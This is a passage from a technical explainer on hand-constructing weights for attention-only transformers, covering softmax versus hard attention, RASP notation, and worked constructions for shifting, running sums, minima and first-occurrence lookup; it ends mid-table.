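# Simple algorithms written by hand into attention-only transformers

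## How an attention layer computes, and what it means to write its weights by hand

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of outputs of the same length. Current large language models are transformers whose tokens are words or pieces of words; in toy problems, the tokens are usually letters or digits. The network represents each token as a vector, and a stack of layers then updates those vectors. Attention layers move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) apply a nonlinear function to each position separately. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs.

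Training normally sets the weights, the numbers inside these layers, but a person can also choose them. For a simple enough task, such as shifting a sequence one place to the right or sorting numbers, someone can write down every matrix and show that the network computes the right answer. Such an explicit choice of weights is called a construction. Theorists use constructions to prove what transformers can compute. Constructions also matter to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights, because they show what a known algorithm looks like as matrices.

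Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, partly to isolate the problems posed by circuits of attention heads, which earlier work on vision models had not faced, and partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. Leaving out MLPs also makes the mathematics far simpler, but they called the omission a major weakness of the work.

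### One attention head, worked through

An embedding is a table that assigns a vector to each token. The model adds a position embedding, a vector that depends only on the place in the sequence, because attention scores would otherwise not depend on token order. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for every possible output token. The token with the largest logit is the model's answer.

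An attention layer contains one or more attention heads. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and computes:

```
score    s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d
weight   A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii))
output   h_i  = A_i1 W_O W_V x_1 + … + A_ii W_O W_V x_i
```

Here d is the dimension of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j. The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the vectors x_i and x_j when the other is fixed. The middle line is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The sums stop at i because the causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The last line is a weighted average of the vectors W_O W_V x_j, and the product W_O W_V is called the head's value map. The four matrices matter only through two products. W_Q^T W_K determines where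 a position attends, and the value map determines what it copies from there. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added.

Suppose the vocabulary has three letters and the input is a b c. The head will record, at every position, where the letter b is. The residual stream has nine coordinates at each position: three for the token, three for the position, and three that start at zero and will hold the answer. The token and position are both one-hot vectors, each with a single 1 that marks which token or position it is.

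```
x_1 = (1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 0,0,0)
x_2 = (0,1,0 | 0,1,0 | 0,0,0)
x_3 = (0,0,1 | 0,0,1 | 0,0,0)
```

Let W_Q add up the three token coordinates. The sum is 1 at every position, so every position has the same query. Let W_K read the coordinate for b and multiply it by 2, and let the value map copy the position coordinates into the empty ones. Queries and keys are single numbers, so d = 1, and the score is 2 where the attended position holds b and 0 elsewhere. At position 3 the scores are 0, 2, 0. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. The head writes these three weights into the empty coordinates as an approximation of the right answer, (0,1,0). Replacing the 2 in W_K with 10 raises the middle weight to 0.9999.

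Position 1 comes out wrong whatever the multiplier. It can attend only to itself and the weights must sum to 1, so the head records a b at position 1 even when there is none. A common fix is to put a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, which is always the same, in front of the input. Its score is set to 5, between the 10 for b and the 0 for other letters, and its position coordinates are left empty. A position with no b to attend to then copies almost nothing. The drawback is that b's score is now only 5 above the next highest, down from 10.

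Most constructions reserve coordinates for each layer's output. Each layer fills in coordinates that were zero until then, and later layers can read everything that earlier ones wrote. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into transformers, compares the result to a straight-line computer program.

Transformer Circuits Thread, the web series in which the 2021 framework appeared, has exercises in writing out heads like this, meant to check that one understands the mechanism down to individual parameters. The solutions include a warning that rotating W_Q and W_K together gives a head that does exactly the same thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that the whole residual stream can also be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The person who wrote the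 head gave b its own coordinate for convenience. A trained model could contain the same head but have no single coordinate that represents b, which matters for anyone who hopes to recognize the construction on sight.

### What is linear, and what is not

If the attention weights A_ij are fixed in advance, a head's output is linear in its input vectors, because it is a sum of those vectors, each multiplied by a constant matrix. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second run keeps those patterns frozen, so its logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

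Linear maps multiply out into sums. Write t_j for the one-hot vector of the token at position j, W_E for the embedding, W_U for the unembedding and W_OV for the value map, and leave position embeddings aside. For a model with one layer,

```
logits_i = W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j  A^h_ij · W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j
```

where h runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding. It depends only on the present token, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which. Every other term is a path through one head, and its matrix is a table that a researcher can read: for each token the head might attend to, how much the head raises or lowers each possible output.

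A two-layer model also has paths that go through a head in the first layer and then one in the second. The attention pattern of such a path is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its value map is the product of their value maps. Twelve heads in each layer would give 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. An MLP between the layers would apply a nonlinear function, so the model would no longer split into a sum of paths like this.

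The tables can explain some of a model's errors. In a one-layer model, for a given amount of attention, a head's effect on the output depends only on the attended token. So a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, and Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this sort in their trained models. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where nothing about the algorithm is mysterious but nobody could hold it in their head.

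Freezing the patterns also leaves out the scores that determine them, and most of the ingenuity in a hand-written algorithm goes into those scores. The scores are bilinear, and a softmax turns them into patterns that depend on the input. From the second layer on, they compare vectors that earlier heads have already changed. When one head feeds only the value map of a later head, the pair moves information in two steps. When it feeds the later head's queries or keys, it changes where that head attends, and a single head with a fixed pattern cannot reproduce this effect. Induction heads, which continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, need this kind of composition.

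Layer normalization, in models that keep it, is the other source of nonlinearity. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues ignore it because it can be merged into the neighboring weights, except for a scaling that varies with the input. Hand-written constructions often store every number x together with −x, so that the mean is zero and the normalization only rescales the vector.

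A construction can use layer normalization to amplify a tiny difference into a clear one. It maps the vector (δ, −δ) to (1, −1) for any δ > 0, however small, provided the formula has no small constant added to the denominator for numerical stability. But all coordinates share one divisor, so the recipe in the *Cookbook* first clips every coordinate to the same size, which requires an MLP. A result about attention-only models with layer normalization does not necessarily hold for those without it, or vice versa.

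### Hard attention, and why longer inputs need larger weights

The b-finding head is meant to produce the weights (0, 1, 0), but softmax gives (0.107, 0.787, 0.107). Hard attention is the idealization in which the head produces the intended pattern exactly. Its three versions differ only in how they treat ties. Leftmost-hard attention puts all the weight on the first position with the highest score, rightmost-hard attention puts it all on the last such position, and average-hard attention splits it equally among all of them. On the input b b c, position 3 of the example head would have weights (1, 0, 0) under the leftmost rule, (0, 1, 0) under the rightmost rule and (½, ½, 0) under the average rule.

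Softmax gives equal weights to equal scores, so sharpening it leads to the average rule. To get one of the other rules, a construction adds a tie-breaker to the score, such as 1/j to favor early positions or −1/j to favor late ones, scaled down so that it never reverses a difference between the original scores. Near the end of a sequence of length n, the tie-breakers of neighboring positions differ by only about 1/n². In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore multiply the scores by a factor proportional to n² when they use this kind of tie-breaker.

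How close does softmax come to hard attention? Suppose one position beats every other by a score gap of at least γ. The exponential at any other position is then at most e^−γ times the winner's, so its weight is at most e^−γ. There are n − 1 such positions. Together they take less than n·e^−γ, and the winner loses the same amount. Adding up the absolute differences gives

```
total difference between hard and soft weights  ≤  2n · e^(−γ)
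```

a bound that the *Cookbook* credits to Edelman and colleagues (2022). With n = 100 and γ = 10 it comes to about 0.009. The factor n is the trouble, because many negligible weights add up.

| Sequence length n | Bound at gap 10 | Weight on the winner at gap 10, worst case | Gap that brings every weight within 0.01 of hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.996 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 13.8 |
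| 1,000,000 | vacuous (above 2) | 0.02 | 18.4 |

The last column follows from a lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025). If the raw gap is g, multiplying the scores by at least (ln(n−1) − ln ε)/g brings each softmax weight within ε of the hard one. The scaled gap needs to grow only logarithmically with the sequence length n, so a sequence a hundred times longer needs a scaled gap about 4.6 larger. If the maximum length is known, one can get this gap by writing a bigger number into W_Q or W_K.

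If the scores stay within fixed bounds, no fixed number works for inputs of unlimited length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that under this condition every individual weight must shrink toward zero as the input grows, and that with a finite vocabulary this happens in every head that attends over the whole input. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement and suggests replacing softmax with a function that can assign a weight of exactly zero.

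In their paper on simulating hard attention, Yang and colleagues trace the difficulty to a 2020 lemma by Hahn. Under ordinary conditions, changing one of n tokens can change any output by at most O(1/n). They list four ways around this limit: scaling the scores with n, rounding the intermediate results, using layer normalization without the stabilizing constant, or letting the position embeddings grow.

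Growing position embeddings can work very well. If the embedding contains j and j², a head can give position j the score 2tj − j², which peaks at j = t and falls off quadratically on both sides. Distant positions then contribute almost nothing, and Yang and colleagues prove error bounds for scores of this shape that do not depend on n. However, the embedding needs entries as large as n².

Errors also carry over from layer to layer. For values that are 0 or 1, the *Cookbook* scales the queries until the gap is ln(8N), where N is the maximum length, so that the error is at most ¼, and then rounds with an MLP. An attention-only model has no MLP, so the error passes into the next layer, where large weights magnify it. The single-layer error bound of Yang and colleagues has one term for new leakage and another for inherited error. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor shrinks the first term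 but enlarges the second. Enough sharpening can still keep the total error small for any fixed number of layers, though the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. The final output can tolerate more error, because the right logit only has to be the largest.

Because real computers have limited precision, softmax and average-hard attention become the same function once the gap γ is large enough that e^−γ rounds to zero.

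### Select, aggregate and the counting of layers

Full matrices bury the algorithm. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a shorter notation as part of RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Its select operation takes a list of keys, a list of queries and a yes-or-no test, and returns a table that marks which keys each query selects. Its aggregate operation takes such a table and a list of values, and averages the selected values for each query. For example,

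```
select(keys [0,1,2], queries [1,2,3], <)  =  T F F


T T F


T T T

aggregate(that table, [10,20,30])  =  [10, 15, 20]
```

`select` represents an attention pattern, and `aggregate` represents the averaging under that pattern, assuming average-hard attention. We can write the b-finding head as `aggregate(select(tokens, "b", =), indices)`.

RASP allows somewhat more than a real attention head can compute. Select accepts any test on a pair of values, whereas an attention score must be bilinear in the two vectors. One-hot vectors still allow any test, because the product of W_Q and W_K can hold its truth table, but with other encodings the test needs a bilinear form. When a query selects nothing, aggregate returns a default value such as 0, which softmax cannot do without something like a BOS token. RASP also allows arbitrary arithmetic and comparisons at each position, which represent MLPs,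 so an attention-only transformer can compute only the linear ones.

A program in this notation determines how many layers the construction needs. Weiss and colleagues treat each aggregate as a head and place it in a later layer than every head whose output it uses. The depth of a construction is then the number of heads on the longest such chain. Heads in the same layer together add one to the depth, and the embedding and unembedding add nothing. Yang and colleagues instead allow one head per layer and replace a layer of k heads with k consecutive layers, which gives a larger depth for the same algorithm.

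A layer count also means little without the assumptions behind it. Reversing a sequence takes two layers in RASP. The first finds the input length n by averaging a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/n. In the second, each position attends to its mirror position. If the position embedding already held the length, one layer would be enough. Counting how often each token occurs takes one head with a BOS token and two without. If a stricter mask stops a position from attending to itself, the previous position becomes the last one available, which makes it easy to pick out.

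Width trades off against precision. One-hot position vectors need as many coordinates as there are positions. The *Cookbook* also describes a version with nearly perpendicular vectors, whose width grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length. The j and j² scheme uses a fixed number of coordinates but needs more digits in each. Some results require one set of weights that works at every length, while others allow new weights for each maximum length. A claim that one layer is too few must therefore include a limit on size.

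The position of the answer also matters because, under a causal mask, only the last position can attend to the whole input. A model can therefore output a running total at every position, but the total of the whole input only at the last. A classifier outputs its answer at the last position, while a language model outputs a prediction at every position.

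## Shifting positions and keeping a running sum

To shift a sequence one place to the right, each position has to output the token before it, so a b c d becomes a b c with the first place left empty. One attention head can do this because it only has to attend to the previous position. A running sum, the total of all the numbers so far, is harder because a head computes averages, and turning an average into a total requires an extra mechanism.

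### The previous-token head

Suppose the embedding gives every position a one-hot vector. The product W_Q^T W_K then acts as a table of scores with a row for each query position and a column for each key position, and whoever builds the head can fill it in freely. (The scores below are those after the division by √d, which larger entries in W_Q can offset.) A shift needs a large number b wherever the key is one place before the query, and 0 everywhere else. For four positions, with dashes where the causal mask blocks attention, the table is:

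```
            key 1   key 2   key 3   key 4
query 1       0       –       –       –
query 2       b       0       –       –
query 3       0       b       0       –
query 4       0       0       b       0
```

With b = 10, the scores at position 4 are 0, 0, 10 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 22,026 and 1, so position 3 gets a weight of about 0.9999 and the other three get about 0.00005 each. The value map copies the token coordinates into empty coordinates, so position 4 then holds its own token and, almost exactly, the token from position 3. In RASP, the head is `aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, =), tokens)`.

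For a shift by k places, the stripe of b's sits k places below the diagonal. This still takes one head in one layer, whereas chaining k shifts by one would take k layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses such shifts as memory to simulate a machine that keeps its data in several queues. Each queue has its own head, which looks back a fixed number of positions to fetch the item at the front. The fetching needs only attention, but an MLP then computes the machine's next state.

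Position 1 has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so it copies its own token. In a shift by k, the first k positions lack a target, so their scores are all 0 and each receives an equal mixture of the tokens so far. Adding a BOS token at position 0 solves both problems if the table has b in the BOS column for each of these rows. The b-finding head had to give BOS a compromise score because whether a b appeared depended on the input. Here the position alone determines whether there is a target, so BOS can have the full score and the gap stays at b.

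A rotation, which is a shift that also moves the last token to the front, is impossible under a causal mask because position 1 cannot attend to the last token. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2025) gives a program for it that attends in both directions. The program copies each position's right-hand neighbor, which identifies the last position because it has no such neighbor, and then sends the last token to every position. It computes a shift in parallel, and each position chooses between the shifted token and the last token. This takes two layers of attention and a choice at each position, which an MLP would normally make.

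A researcher can also look for this table of scores in a trained model by multiplying the model's position embeddings through W_Q^T W_K and checking for a stripe just below the diagonal. This works whatever coordinates the model uses, because rotating the residual stream leaves the scores unchanged.

### Cheaper ways to encode the position

The shift is a special case of index lookup, in which each position i holds a position number q_i and fetches the value stored at position q_i. For the shift, q_i is i − 1. In other algorithms, an earlier layer computes q_i from the input, and the head compares it with the position numbers in the keys. One-hot vectors make this comparison easy but require a wide embedding.

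In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues apply the j and j² scheme to the shift by making i − 1 the target, so the score is

```
s_ij  =  2(i−1)j − j²  =  (i−1)² − (j − (i−1))²
```

The first form shows that the score is bilinear, with (i−1, 1) as the query and (2j, −j²) as the key. In the second form, the term (i−1)² is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving only a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target. At position 4, the scores for j = 1 to 4 are 5, 8, 9 and 8.

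Position 3's score is 1 higher than its neighbors' scores, the same gap that one-hot vectors give before any scaling. Softmax on the raw scores gives position 3 a weight of only 0.57 and each neighbor 0.21. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises position 3's weight to 0.9999, and it stays there on long inputs, unlike the one-hot head's weight.

The quadratic score needs three position coordinates, which hold 1, j and j². Replacing i − 1 with i − k gives a shift by k. If i − k is negative, the nearest available position is BOS at position 0, so the head automatically attends to BOS. Large entries limit the sequence length in practice, because 32-bit floating point represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, so j² may be inexact once j exceeds 4,096. Strobl and colleagues store j/n and (j/n)² instead, where n is the sequence length. This keeps the entries small but shrinks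 the gap between the two highest scores to 1/n², so long sequences are still difficult.

The *Cookbook* has another predecessor construction with an even simpler encoding, a constant 1 and the sign (−1)^i, which is −1 at odd positions and +1 at even ones. It uses two heads under rightmost-hard attention. One head scores even positions higher, so from an odd position it picks the last even position, which is the predecessor. The other head scores odd positions higher and finds the predecessor from even positions. Only one head is correct at each position, so the construction needs an MLP to select that head's output.

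The MLP chooses between the two candidate values with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Let x and y be the candidates, both between 0 and 1, and let p be 1 if x is the right one and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + p − 1) + ReLU(y − p) returns the right candidate, because subtracting 1 makes the wrong one zero or negative. The construction also has to output 0 at position 1. A head detects that position by averaging the signs seen so far and flipping the sign of the result, which gives 1 at position 1 and at most ⅓ everywhere else. An MLP again turns this difference into a yes or no.

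An attention-only model can attend to the previous position with one head, which avoids the choice between heads. The attention score can multiply the query's sign by the key's sign, and −(−1)^i (−1)^j is +1 when positions i and j have opposite parity and −1 when they have the same parity. The last position before i with opposite parity is always i − 1, so the same head works for even and odd i. With BOS at position 0, it also works for position 1.

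The parity score is the same for all positions of opposite parity, so its gap of 2 separates only odd from even, and plain softmax would average every second token. Adding j to 1.5 times the parity score breaks the ties in favor of later positions. At position 4, for example, the scores become 2.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The predecessor then scores at least 2 higher than every other position at any length, with embedding entries that grow only as fast as N. Unlike the quadratic score, however, this one cannot shift by an arbitrary k.

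| Position encoding | Coordinates for the position | Gap before scaling | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | N | 1 | Width grows with the maximum length |
| Nearly perpendicular vectors | proportional to log N | ½, if different vectors have dot products of at most ¼ | The embedding must also hold the vector of the target position |
| 1, j and j² | 3 | 1 | Entries as large as N² |
| 1 and (−1)^j | 2 | 2 between odd and even, 0 among positions of the same parity | Needs the rightmost rule, and an MLP in the two-head version |

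All four encodings can produce nearly the same attention pattern from quite different scores. With the factor of 10, the scores at position 4 are 50, 80, 90 and 80 for the quadratic head and 0, 0, 10 and 0 for the one-hot head. When comparing a trained head with a construction, it helps to first subtract the highest score in each row, which leaves the softmax unchanged. This gives −40, −10, 0 and −10 for the quadratic head and −10, −10, 0 and −10 for the one-hot head. Both rows peak at position 3, but the quadratic scores form a broad ridge rather than a clean stripe.

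### Equal attention gives a running mean

If W_Q is zero, every score is 0. Softmax then gives equal weight to all the positions that the causal mask leaves open, so position i puts a weight of 1/i on each of the first i positions. This pattern is exact at any length, whereas a softmax shift needs a large enough gap between scores and still puts some weight on other positions. The value map writes the number that each token stands for to an empty coordinate. With one-hot tokens, a single row of the value map can hold the numbers for the whole vocabulary.

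The head therefore writes the running mean. For the input 0, +1, −3, +2, +1, +1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | +1 | −3 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Running sum | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Running mean | 0 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The sum is 1 at both position 2 and position 5, but the means are 0.5 and 0.2. Strobl and colleagues note that a divisor that changes with position makes it harder for any later step to compare or add these values across positions.

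The model can't simply multiply the mean by i to get the running sum. The position embedding can supply i, but both numbers are then in the residual stream, and after the head has written the mean, the model has only linear maps left. These can multiply a coordinate by a constant but not by another coordinate. Attention does multiply one activation by another when it compares queries with keys, but the product only affects where a head attends.

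Even an MLP does not multiply exactly. The *Cookbook* approximates the product with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to quadratic near zero. The error can be as large as ¼(|x| + |y|)³. Multiplying a mean of 0.2 by position 5 should give 1, but the error bound is about 35, so the model would have to scale both numbers down first and scale the product back up afterwards.

The *Cookbook* cites a theorem that if a transformer's position embeddings are bounded, every value it computes is bounded too, even with layer normalization. A running sum can grow without limit, so a model with fixed weights and bounded embeddings cannot store it as a plain number at every length. Constructions usually store a count C as C/i or C/n instead.

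### Ways to recover the sum

No correction is needed if the model uses the answer at only one known length. When every input has six numbers and only the last position matters, the value map can multiply by 6. In the example, the head then outputs 0, 3, −4, 0, 1.2 and 2. The last value is the correct total, but the values at positions 2, 3 and 5 are wrong.

A BOS token can extend this to every position up to a maximum length N if it takes the surplus weight, so that the divisor stays constant. For a number M larger than N, ordinary positions get the score 0, and BOS gets the score ln(M − i) when the query is at position i. The exponentials add up to i + (M − i) = M at every position, so each number has the weight 1/M. If BOS stands for the number 0 and the value map multiplies by M, the head writes the exact running sum. With M = 7, for example, BOS has the score ln 4 at position 3, the numbers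 0, 1 and −3 each have the weight 1/7, and the result is 7 × (0 + 1 − 3)/7 = −2.

This construction uses one layer, with no MLP or layer normalization, and works with negative numbers. But it depends on the graded weights that softmax produces, so it has no counterpart under hard attention. It also needs new weights whenever the maximum length grows, which is why the theorem about bounded values doesn't apply to it.

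Another method, which Strobl and colleagues trace to earlier papers by Yao and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal, uses layer normalization. Suppose position i holds both the mean S/i and the number 1/i. Layer normalization rescales the vector (S/i, 1/i, −S/i, −1/i) to a fixed length, which removes the factor 1/i. In the example, positions 2 and 5 have (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2) in the first two coordinates, and both vectors become (1, 1, −1, −1). Positions with equal sums now have equal vectors, so a later head can match them.

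This requires layer normalization to act on those four coordinates alone, so the *Cookbook* inserts an extra linear map that masks the others. Neighboring sums also have nearly the same vector. When a head looks up the sum 10, the score for 10 is only about 0.00016 higher than the score for 11, and this gap shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth power of the sum.

Strobl and colleagues recover the sum with a second attention layer and no layer normalization. They number the positions from 0 to n − 1 and place an extra default position, which works like a BOS token, in front. The position encoding holds i/n, (i/n)² and 1/(i+2), and the model stores every integer k as k/n. Write p_i for the sum up to and including position i. The first layer attends equally under a causal mask. Because of the default position it averages over i + 2 places, and the second layer uses the result in its scores:

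```
layer 1 writes   p_i / ((i+2)·n)

layer 2 scores   s_ij  =  2 · p_i/((i+2)·n) · j/n  −  1/(i+2) · (j/n)²
                       =  (2·p_i·j − j²) / ((i+2)·n²)
```

The numerator is again the quadratic lookup score, which peaks at j = p_i. The divisor i + 2 now divides every score in the row equally, so it doesn't change which score is highest. The second layer attends to the position whose number equals the sum and copies that position's label, j/n. Because the model uses the sum to select a position, it never has to multiply the mean by anything.

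Take n = 6 and the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. At position 3, the fourth number, the sum is 3. The first layer writes 3/(5·6) = 0.1. In the second layer the scores for j = 0 to 5 are 0, 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, all divided by 180. The highest belongs to position 3, and the head copies 3/6. (The last line of the proof prints the sum up to position i − 1, but the definitions before it give the sum up to i, so this looks like a slip in an index.)

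When positions serve as addresses, a sum of n or more has no position of its own, so the last position gets the highest score and the result is n − 1. Every input must be a whole number from 0 to n − 1, because negative totals and fractions have no address either. The method therefore can't handle the running example, which contains −3.

The second layer also has no causal mask. If the input starts with 2 and 3, the total at position 1 is already 5, so the head has to attend to position 5, which a mask would hide. The exception is counting, where the inputs are only 0s and 1s. If BOS has the number 0, the count at position i is at most i, so the head never has to attend to a later position, and two layers of causal attention are enough.

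The construction needs much larger scores with softmax. The gap in the second layer is 1/((i+2)n²), which is about one millionth at the end of a sequence of 100 numbers. Raising it to 10 would require multiplying the scores by about ten million. Strobl and colleagues avoid this by assuming average-hard attention, which works with a gap of any size.

All of this trouble comes from the normalization that makes attention weights sum to 1. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) defines an attention layer with an exchangeable normalizer, a function that turns the list of raw scores into weights. Softmax and average-hard attention are two possible choices. Suppose instead that the function leaves the scores unchanged:

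```
h_i  =  s_i1 W_O W_V x_1 + … + s_ii W_O W_V x_i
```

A head whose queries and keys are both the constant 1 now gives every number a weight of 1, so it outputs the exact running sum at any length, including for negative numbers and fractions. The one-hot shift also becomes exact. With b = 1, it copies only the predecessor, and it copies nothing at position 1.

Without softmax, attention can no longer pick out the highest score. The quadratic lookup fails completely, because its scores of 5, 8, 9 and 8 would be used directly as weights. The compact encodings rely on softmax to reduce the weight of everything below the maximum to almost nothing, but the same normalization prevents equal attention from adding numbers up.

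### When the answer is only a token

A model that outputs tokens does not need the sum as a number in its residual stream. It is enough for the right token to have the largest logit, and linear maps can arrange that. Let the head attend equally to BOS and all the numbers so far, and give BOS the number 0 and a marker coordinate with the value 1. The head then writes S/(i+1) and 1/(i+1). If the vocabulary contains a token for each possible sum c, the unembedding can give it the logit

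```
2c · S/(i+1)  −  c² · 1/(i+1)  =  (2cS − c²) / (i+1)
```

which is largest when c = S. This is the second layer of Strobl and colleagues with the output tokens in place of positions. The vocabulary can include negative numbers, so the restriction to non-negative sums disappears. One layer of ordinary softmax attention therefore predicts the exact running sum, with no MLP. At position 3 of the example, where S = −2, the logits for −3, −2 and −1 are 0.75, 1 and 0.75. The margin is only 1/(i+1), so a confident answer requires large weights. The sum also exists only in the logits, where no later layer can use it.

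An even simpler circuit suffices if the question is only whether the running sum is negative, zero or positive. Wilhelm, who took apart a small model trained on this task, designed an attention-only circuit for it with 38 weights. The sum and the mean always have the same sign, because they differ by the positive factor i, so the model needs neither i nor 1/i. Let m be the running mean, without a BOS token this time, and set the logits to

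```
positive     a · m
negative    −a · m
zero         c,    with 0 < c < a/N
```

for some positive number a. The constant c can come from a coordinate that is 1 for every token. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the sequence has at most N of them. If the sum is positive, it is at least 1, so the mean is at least 1/N and a · m is at least a/N. This is more than c, while −a · m is negative, and the model answers "positive." A negative sum works the same way with the signs reversed. If the sum is zero, the first two logits are both 0 and c is the largest. The classifier is therefore right at every position of every such sequence.

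Its probabilities are less impressive. With N = 6, a = 6 and c = 0.5, the example gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit for "positive" | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Logit for "zero" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Longer sequences make this worse. If a stays at 6 and N rises to 1,000, c has to be below 0.006, and the model gives "zero" a probability of barely more than one third when the sum is zero. It still picks the right answer every time. But training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability of the right answer, so it would keep increasing the model's weights. Setting c to 10 and a to 20N makes the right logit exceed the others by at least 10 at every position. For sequences of 1,000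 numbers, that means a = 20,000.

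## Finding a minimum, finding a first occurrence, and sorting

A head gives every position the same weight when it computes a running sum. To find the smallest number in a list, it has to put nearly all its weight on one position, and the numbers determine which one. The same is true of finding the first occurrence of a token and of sorting, where most of the work is choosing the attention scores.

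### The minimum and the maximum

Let every query be the constant 1, and let each key be −b times the number at that position, so that smaller numbers get higher scores. With one-hot tokens, W_K is a single row that holds −b·v for each number v in the vocabulary. The value map writes the number itself. For the list 7, 3, 5, the last position computes:

| b | Weight on 7 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 5 | Output |
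|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.0001 |
| −5 | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 6.9999 |

With b = 0 this is the averaging head again, and with a negative b it finds the maximum. The construction uses one head in one layer, without an MLP or layer normalization. Under a causal mask, every position outputs the minimum so far.

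The output is a weighted average, so it can never be below the true minimum. A number x above the minimum has a weight of at most e^(−bx), so it raises the output by at most x·e^(−bx). For whole numbers and b ≥ 1, this is largest at x = 1, so the error for n numbers is at most (n−1)·e^(−b), however widely the numbers range. Setting b to ln(2(n−1)), about 7.6 for 1,000 numbers, keeps the error below ½, so rounding gives the right answer. With b = 5, the head outputs 3.87 for a single 3 among a thousand 4s, which rounds to 4, so a value of b that works at training lengths can fail on longer inputs.

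If the list contains decimals, two numbers can have almost the same score, but then confusing them hardly changes the output. The product x·e^(−bx) is at most 0.37/b for any x.

A model that outputs tokens can fail in a different way, because repeats of a larger number can together outweigh the minimum. Suppose the value map copies the one-hot token and the model answers with the token with the most total weight. For the list 3, 4, 4, 4 and b = 1, the 3 has a weight of 0.475 and the three 4s have a total of 0.525, so the model answers 4. A larger b fixes this too.

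An MLP can compute the smaller of two numbers exactly, using the formula x − ReLU(x − y) given by Yang and colleagues. But both numbers must already be at the same position, so attention has to bring them together first.

RASP needs two layers to find the minimum because its select operation only marks each position as selected or not, and cannot rank them. In a set of RASP puzzles by Weiss and colleagues, the first layer counts how many other positions come before each one in sorted order, with ties going to the earlier position. For 5, 3, 2, 5, 2 the counts are 3, 2, 0, 4, 1. The second layer fetches the number whose count is 0. Their original RASP paper also sketches an operation called select_best, which keeps only the highest-scoring of the selected positions, and uses it to save a layer when matching brackets. It would reduce the minimum to one layer as well. The number of layers in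 a RASP program is therefore only an upper bound on the number softmax attention needs.

Duplicates cause no problem when the head copies values. For 3, 5, 3 and b = 5, each 3 gets almost half the weight and the output is 3.00005. But if the value map copies the position number instead, the head averages positions 1 and 3 and outputs 2, which is the position of the 5. With one-hot positions, it would output about (½, 0, ½), which identifies both positions of the 3. To output a single position, the head needs a way to break ties.

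### Where a given token first occurs

Suppose the head should find the first b in a sequence of at most N tokens. Its score can combine a bonus B for a match with a penalty p for each step to the right:

```
s_j  =  B · [token at j is b]  −  p · j
```

The bracket is 1 if the token is b and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of a number that depends on the token and a number that depends on the position, so one key can hold it. How large must B and p be? Let f be the position of the first b. A later b, at position j, scores p(j − f) less, which is at least p. An earlier token that is not b lacks the bonus but has a smaller penalty, so it scores B − p(f − j) less. In the worst case the only b is at position N and the other token is at position 1, which leaves a gap of B − p(N − 1). For a score gap of at least γ against every other position, it is therefore enough to choose

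```
p = γ    and    B = γN
```

For a b a b, with N = 4 and γ = 5, this means p = 5 and B = 20. The table compares this choice with two bad ones.

| B | p | Scores at positions 1 to 4 | Weight on position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −5, 10, −15, 0 | 0.99995 |
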